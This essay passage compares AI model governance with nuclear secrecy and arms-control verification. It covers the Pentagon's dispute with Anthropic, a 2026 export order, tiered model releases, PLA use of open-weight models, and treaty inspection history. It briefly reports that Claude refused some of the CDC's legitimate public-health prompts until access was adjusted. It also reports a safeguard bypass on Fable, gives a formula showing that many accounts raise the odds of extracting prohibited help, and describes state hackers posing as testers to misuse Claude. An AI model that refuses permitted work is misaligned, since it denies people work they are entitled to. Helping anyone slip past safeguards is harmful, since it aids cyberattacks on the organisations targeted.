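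The government tried to enforce this in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. As a result, no higher court ruled on whether the government can keep privately discovered information secret.

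Congress loosened these rules to allow civilian nuclear power. The 1946 act had given the government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. The 1954 act let companies own and run reactors under licence, and over the next few years officials released most of the information needed to design one. Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed civilian reactors, while the Department of Energy and its short-lived predecessor have overseen the weapons plants. A 1983 law forbids using fissile material from licensed civilian reactors in nuclear explosives.

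The physical separation between civilian and military nuclear production was never complete. The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for warheads and steam for a power station, and enrichment plants built for the bomb programme later supplied civilian reactors. Since 2003 Watts Bar, a commercial power station in Tennessee, has produced tritium, a gas that increases the explosive power of warheads. The 1983 law doesn't prohibit this because it covers only fissile material, and tritium isn't fissile.

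Officials could release the design of a power reactor and keep the design of a warhead secret because these were separate bodies of information. Model weights don't divide into civilian and military parts. Congress could make the weights of the most capable models secret as soon as training ends and still let developers sell access to them. But every customer's request would run on the same weights that could do secret military work. Developers would still have to block particular uses for particular people, which they already do without such a law.

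### What separates the military's Claude from everyone else's

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, versions made for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial product and how the government's version differs.

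Anthropic first trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. On the commercial version, separate software also monitors for harmful activity and can intervene. The monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and it can't interrupt the model.

The last layer is a usage policy that customers accept by contract. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans resemble the limits on use in treaties, but a company imposed them on a state. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing the bans.

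The version a customer gets depends on more than whether the customer is a civilian. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. For a time, this civilian agency faced tighter limits than agencies that spy on foreign governments. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to allow the work.

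### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked it to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its CEO, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

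The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department under the new title Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

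Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Within days, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had withdrawn Claude from their staff.

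On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Both let him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
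| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations. In a later court statement, he based this complaint on a meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban.

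Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot then access, alter or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before approving. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

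Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, in breach of the First Amendment. She cited an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a deal. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to make contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court reached the opposite result mainly because the statute it applied is broader. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, even if its motives are good. The judges did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But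 they disagreed with her about the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public statements.

Katsas's reading could cover almost any software supplier. Every developer of a general-purpose model trains it to refuse some requests, and The National Law Review notes that a company able to cut off service for non-payment might also qualify. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct, like the sabotage listed beside it. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

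Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin underestimated the military problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that officers face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious even if Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, because an officer still has to know before an operation whether the contract permits a planned use and whether the model will refuse a request. But it is a better argument for choosing a different supplier than for banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

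On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not stop other agencies from using it.

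Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage, quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the designation still stood. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". But Claude had been harder to give up than Hegseth's deadline implied. The same coverage cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, while the dispute was in court, news reports said the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

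### What the designation cost

Direct sales to the Pentagon were a small part of Anthropic's revenue, but the wider ban threatened much more of it. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the ban returned, revenue from defence contractors and related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunctions prevented most of these losses. The appeals judges doubted that the designation had badly damaged Anthropic's reputation, because investors had reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion in the meantime.

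The ban also burdens companies that use Claude for both civilian and military work. The rule forbids contractors to use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Some companies may remove Claude everywhere, even from civilian work that the ban doesn't formally cover, because that is simpler than proving which employees used it for what.

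The government never carried out its threat to force Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude. It didn't need to, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers who, he said, had raised no such concerns. A single company's use limit therefore does little to restrain a state that can buy a similar model elsewhere. The problem did not arise in the same form for warheads, because the contractors that ran the government's weapons plants had no usage policy for the finished bombs.

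### The export order of 12 June 2026

The government used a stronger power over the same company on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

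*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable and Mythos share a model, and the safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using its most powerful cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed those abilities in only one specific case and probably worked on other public models too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company argued that the government would essentially halt all new releases if it applied the same standard to everyone.

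The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French engineer working in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as customers abroad. Anthropic said this scope left it no choice but to turn the models off for everyone.

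An email address and a payment card don't prove citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and Anthropic may have no record of the person behind them. Greenberg Traurig warns that a business would have to trace every tool, automated agent and sales system that could pass a request to a controlled model. Businesses whose staff were all American also lost access, although older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

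Access returned in two stages, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were few and known.

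Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic announced it would give federal authorities frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to government priorities. It said it would also work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures and a shared plan for responding to them.

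Only Anthropic made these commitments, although it hoped they would become rules for the whole industry. In its reply to the order, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Instead, it agreed to closer supervision after a shutdown. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific reasons for that shutdown.

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd for the order to deny Britain the best American models while the government allowed exports of advanced chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a kind of munition. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American companies and return to China, helping the country the controls were aimed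 at.

Girnus also recalled that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had mostly failed. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, and in the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Netscape therefore offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners a weaker version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher took about eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key. Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption from published research, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

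Fable was easier to control than encryption because its weights stayed on servers, so Anthropic could end access worldwide in an evening. The government could not have recalled an open-weight model this way. It can treat a hosted model as a strategic asset in that it can quickly deny the model to foreigners, but it does not control the model as it controls a warhead. It had to act through a company, which could comply immediately only by denying the model to Americans as well.

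The power also gives officials leverage in other disputes. In October Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Bove notes that the possibility of another shutdown was a risk to Anthropic's plan to sell shares. An order against a warhead plant would not have deprived private investors of their company's main product.

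### Split releases

Developers had begun to sort users into tiers before the Commerce Department intervened. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. In June it added Fable for the general public. The later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep this arrangement.

OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to the Free Press Journal, the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

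These tiers don't separate civilian from military users. A private company that protects a power grid may qualify for the fuller version, while an army unit may not. Vetting can establish who a customer is and what it says it will do, but not whether the customer will repair a software flaw or exploit it.

A tier also depends on safeguards that work most of the time rather than always. Let p be the chance that a forbidden request gets through and q the chance that the developer closes the account after an attempt. If both stay the same at every attempt, the chance of at least one success before the account closes is

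p / (p + q − pq).

Suppose each attempt to get prohibited help from a model has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding and a 5 percent chance of getting the account closed. A user with one account then has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding before it is closed. Someone with 50 accounts, each treated independently, has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding with at least one. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so a developer can gain as much from checking who opens accounts as from improving its filters. Reactor fuel has no comparable weakness, because raising uranium from 4 percent enrichment to 90 percent requires a physical process.

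Tiered access gives defenders time, but it does not permanently reserve any particular ability for them, because open-weight models catch up even if nobody breaches the restricted tier. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by only four to seven months. A developer can renew the advantage by holding back the best functions of each new model.

### Commercial models in the Chinese military

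In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a tool that Chinese researchers had built from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Some of the researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could process intelligence and answer questions about operations. That is very little data by AI training standards. Reuters could not establish how capable the tool was or whether the PLA used it.

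Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no permission to use Llama. But it could not take back the weights that researchers at a Chinese military institute had already downloaded and adapted. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use the model.

Since early 2025 most of the evidence has concerned DeepSeek. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. In October 2025 Reuters published its own review of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It described a military vehicle from Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, that used DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions at up to 50 kilometres an hour. In another case, a university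 team claimed its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

These records show what the PLA wants to buy and what researchers say they have built. They are much weaker evidence of what its units use, because a tender may not lead to a purchase and a university team has reason to advertise its results. The comparison with human planners also does little to show whether the assessments were good. Still, given the number of separate projects, the PLA is probably at least testing commercial models widely.

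The PLA also buys AI from companies outside the traditional arms industry. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Most of the suppliers that won more than one contract were neither state-owned defence companies nor established military research institutes. This fits a government policy of using civilian technology for military purposes.

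DeepSeek's licences show how little a developer's terms can do to keep a civilian model out of military use. The licence for the original release of its V3 model, in December 2024, forbade military use "in any way". A month later, DeepSeek published R1 under a standard open-source licence with no such ban. The PLA could have run either model just as easily, and only a Chinese court could readily have enforced the V3 ban against it.

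Developers have somewhat more control over models they host than over models whose weights can be downloaded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. It did not say that the group belonged to the PLA. The group had posed as legitimate security testers. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned those affected, but it acted only after a few of the intrusions had succeeded. If the group had used downloaded weights, Anthropic could not have detected the activity or cut off access.

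By December 2026 the American government had also restricted DeepSeek. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see the restriction as part of a growing use of supply-chain powers, the kind Hegseth used against Anthropic. Such powers can keep a Chinese model out of American government systems, but a PLA unit that already has DeepSeek's or Llama's weights can still use them.

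## Why warheads and missiles could be counted

A rule about how people may use an AI model is hard to check because outsiders rarely see how it is used. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly avoided this problem with missiles. From 1972 they limited objects that each side could see on the other's territory, and they later sent inspectors to check weapons that satellites could not count reliably.

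### From silos to warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to two agreements in 1972. One limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the other put a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A launcher is the silo for a land-based missile or the tube for one aboard a submarine. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including those under construction.

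Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside. This left a large gap in the agreement, because warheads do the damage and both countries were learning to fit one missile with several, each aimed at a different target. They could therefore add thousands of warheads without building a new silo.

SALT II, signed in 1979, narrowed the gap by counting missiles by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted towards a lower ceiling. Each side could observe the other's test flights, so neither needed to look inside the other's silos. The U.S. Senate never voted on the treaty, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

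START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. It attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten to the American Peacekeeper and three to the Minuteman III. The 50 Peacekeepers therefore counted as 500 warheads even if some carried fewer. Inspectors only had to check that no missile carried more than its attributed number.

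New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. It kept an artificial rule for bombers, counting each deployed bomber as one warhead. Bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

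The American force of 2020 shows how the rule worked. Its 400 ICBMs, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers added up to exactly 700. The ICBMs carried one warhead each. If the submarine missiles carried four each on average, the treaty total would be

400 × 1 + 240 × 4 + 60 × 1 = 1,420 warheads,

which is under the ceiling. But if each bomber could carry 16 weapons, the same force could deliver 2,320. The two sides accepted a count that was wrong by hundreds of warheads because both could check it.

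### How each side checked the other

National technical means are the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to observe the other side's weapons without entering its territory. They include cameras in orbit, radars that follow test flights, and antennas that pick up the data a test missile radios to the ground. The 1972 agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors or deliberately hiding weapons from them. START I also required the owner to help the other side observe. To remove a heavy bomber from the count, the owner had to cut up the aircraft and leave the pieces in the open for 90 days, where satellites could photograph them.

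Satellites cannot see under a missile's nose cone, so New START needed two more methods. The first was data exchange, in which each government gave the other a full account twice a year of its strategic missiles, launchers and bombers, including their locations. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and the owner had to report moving one between bases or taking it out of service.

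On-site inspections checked whether the data were true. Each side could make 18 a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the crew opened its top. The hosts could cover the warheads so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

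A few such visits could expose large-scale cheating. Suppose a country put extra warheads on one in five of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. The chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If the country cheated on only one missile in fifty, the chance would fall to about 18 percent, but a few warheads beyond the 1,550 allowed would hardly change the military balance.

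### What remains after New START

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021. The Biden administration and Russia extended it for five years without conditions, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from an American defence think tank. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would still respect the numerical ceilings. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it ended on 5 February 2026.

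No treaty has since limited the number of American and Russian strategic weapons. The treaty's ban on either country interfering with the other's satellites lapsed too. The two countries had already abandoned the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights.

A few narrower commitments survive. Under a 1988 agreement, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 still bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges both countries to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but it sets no numerical limits. Each side can still photograph the other's silos, but satellites alone leave it much less certain about the warheads inside.

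### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state willing to keep its promises often refuses inspections because they would also expose other secrets, which a rival could use in a war or an arms race. Governments often explain the lack of arms control by the fear that a rival will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, because a state that complies could always prove it by giving inspectors enough access, and both sides would then save the cost of a race.

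Any agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that has promised not to arm may try to do so in secret. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, monitoring deters it if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

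Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding a race or a war, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much more the cheat gets from succeeding than from being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

If λ = 0.1, S = 5, k = 1 and the gain from cheating, G, is 40, the rival needs at least a 56 percent chance of detecting an unfinished effort. If G is only 20, an 11 percent chance is enough. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred weapons to need less monitoring than a ban, because a secret weapon matters more when the other side has none.

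The second requirement puts an upper limit on τ. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. If each state can detect enough cheating with its own satellites and spies, nobody has to let inspectors in and the problem disappears.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this pattern. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies could count them. The great powers limited them without inspections. They failed to agree on limits on air and land forces, which would have required inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low their stocks of war material were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

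The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could lose track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed permanent access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

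Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to both sides' new belief that inspections were fairly safe. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds of talks and wanted better relations with the West. The effect of the better inspection plan therefore can't be separated from the effect of the new leader in this case.

After the Gulf War of 1991, nobody found a way to verify that Iraq had no banned weapons without endangering Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the service that both hid his weapons programmes and guarded his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide.

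### How dual use affects the problem

In a later paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe explain which technologies make this conflict worse. Nearly every military technology has some civilian counterpart, and they argue that agreements depend on two features of the relationship between them.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, where and how users deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. A warship with heavy guns and armour looks different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a rival needs more access to be sure of compliance.

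Integration is how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on the number of uses and on how cheap each additional unit is. When integration is high, giving inspectors access is more dangerous, because an inspector checking one weapon will probably see many other things. Inspecting a drone factory, for example, could reveal how the country makes its permitted military drones and expose a company's trade secrets.

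To test the argument, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They counted five of these as two episodes each because the technologies changed so much over time, making 29 episodes in all.

| Combination | Prediction | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects for agreement | 2: rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements on both |
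| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities | 6: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, early rockets, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on the first three, none on the others |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Agreement possible with little or restricted inspection | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements |
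| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreement | 5: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, with serious verification problems |

For technologies that were easy to distinguish but widely used, governments kept inspectors away from their secrets in two ways. In eight instances, including machine guns and warships, they agreed limits without inspections and relied on their own intelligence gathering. In seven others, including combat aircraft and armoured vehicles, they allowed inspections but restricted them by place or time. The Korean armistice of 1953, for instance, let inspectors count weapons only at certain ports of entry. Air defences and submarines appear in both groups because governments treated the strategic and tactical versions differently. Airships, railcars and torpedoes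 are weak evidence because victors imposed the limits on them after wars.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone.

### The missile freeze that failed

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Rockets had few uses then, but military rockets were hard to tell from civilian ones. The Soviet Union had launched its first satellite on a version of its first ICBM, and one of the main American space rockets used a modified Thor missile as its first stage. Both countries launched missiles and spacecraft from similar above-ground pads.

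American satellites could already find the sites. A U.S. intelligence estimate of December 1962 said that analysts had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. A Soviet factory could therefore have built boosters for space and stored them for use as missiles.

The American plan relied on inspectors to close this loophole. Both countries would declare their missile and booster factories, announce their production plans and explain the purpose of every space booster. They would also give notice of each launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. The plan set no limit on the number of space boosters. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately had doubts too, because inspectors might have learned how American warheads worked and how they evaded missile defences.

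Over the following years the two kinds of rocket became less alike. A missile has to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so both militaries moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, and later put some on mobile launchers. Many missiles also came to use solid fuel, which crews don't have to load before launch. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier payloads, mostly kept liquid fuel, and stood for days on open pads surrounded by towers and service vehicles. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the Soviet missile and space programmes apart. In the SALT negotiations the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit launchers.

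Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites, which let each side monitor the other without the other's help. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 intelligence estimate emphasized physical differences between the rockets rather than better photographs. The two explanations partly depend on each other, because a silo's distinctive features help with identification only if the other side can see them.

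Two other changes made SALT easier. The 1964 plan would have covered production, which takes place indoors, whereas the 1972 agreement counted finished launchers. The Soviet Union was well behind in 1964 and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have preserved its disadvantage. By 1972 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States. The move into silos probably made it possible to verify a limit without inspections, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union became willing to accept one.

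### Why satellites went the other way

Satellites were easy to tell apart in the 1960s, when each could do only a few things, but this became harder later. Spy satellites usually flew close to the poles so that the whole Earth passed beneath them, and in 1969 an American analyst showed that public details of a Soviet satellite's orbit and radio signals were often enough to work out its purpose. American officials were confident that they would notice a large deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, so they accepted the Outer Space Treaty without inspections.

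The treaty's success is weak evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because neither side had much reason to cheat. Ground-based missiles delivered nuclear warheads more cheaply and effectively than satellites could.

From the 1970s, spacecraft could manoeuvre close together and dock. A craft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, communications and finding targets, and shipping and other industries also used them. An inspector looking for one weapon might now learn a lot about how the other side's military worked.

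The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but failed to agree each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. American negotiators refused but could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle would never attack a satellite. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because many systems built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that inspections could reveal too much.

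The timing makes this stronger evidence than most of the other cases. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress, so a general breakdown in relations can't explain why they agreed on missiles but not on satellites. The records from the talks show that verification was at least a large part of the problem, though the United States may have valued the two limits differently.

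### Inspecting plants that make civilian products

Missiles became easy to tell apart from space rockets, but enrichment plants remained dual-use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore relies on nuclear safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the material. For a given period,

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

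Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits.

The accounts alone cannot detect every diversion. A large reprocessing plant might handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about eight tonnes of plutonium. A 1 percent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, and the IAEA's rough figure for one weapon is eight kilograms. Accounting also covers only declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme alongside the nuclear activities they had been checking. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives it more information and wider access, but countries can refuse to sign it.

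Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments tolerate this intrusion because nuclear plants are isolated from other activities, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear technology, but mentioned no wider military risk. They also thought inspections could reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

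However, only countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons must accept full nuclear safeguards. The five weapon states that the treaty recognises, including the United States and Russia, choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection. Safeguards show that countries can accept inspectors in dual-use plants, but not that rival nuclear powers would open their most sensitive plants to each other.

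The chemical industry is much larger and has more commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production and possession of chemical weapons, but companies need some of the same substances. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit a selection of these plants, and made 241 visits in 2019.

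Chemical companies helped shape the rules for these visits, which are meant to avoid exposing a plant's whole production process. Inspectors check whether the plant's activities match its declaration and whether it is making banned chemicals. They can set their analysis equipment to report only substances relevant to the convention, so it does not identify a company's other products. They must keep what they learn confidential.

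A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site. The host may then cover equipment, remove unrelated papers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. In 1984 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all government sites, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected to proposing terms that the United States could not accept itself.

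No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks. Routine visits to declared plants are therefore much better at keeping ordinary industry within the rules than at stopping a determined government.

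The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing verification system. A laboratory can grow a dangerous organism to make either a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can quickly become a large supply. Members can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. They have also agreed to exchange information each year, but many do not.

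The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would put biodefence and trade secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheats. The convention set a legal norm against biological weapons, but its members had no regular way to check whether others obeyed it.

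### The proposal for international ownership

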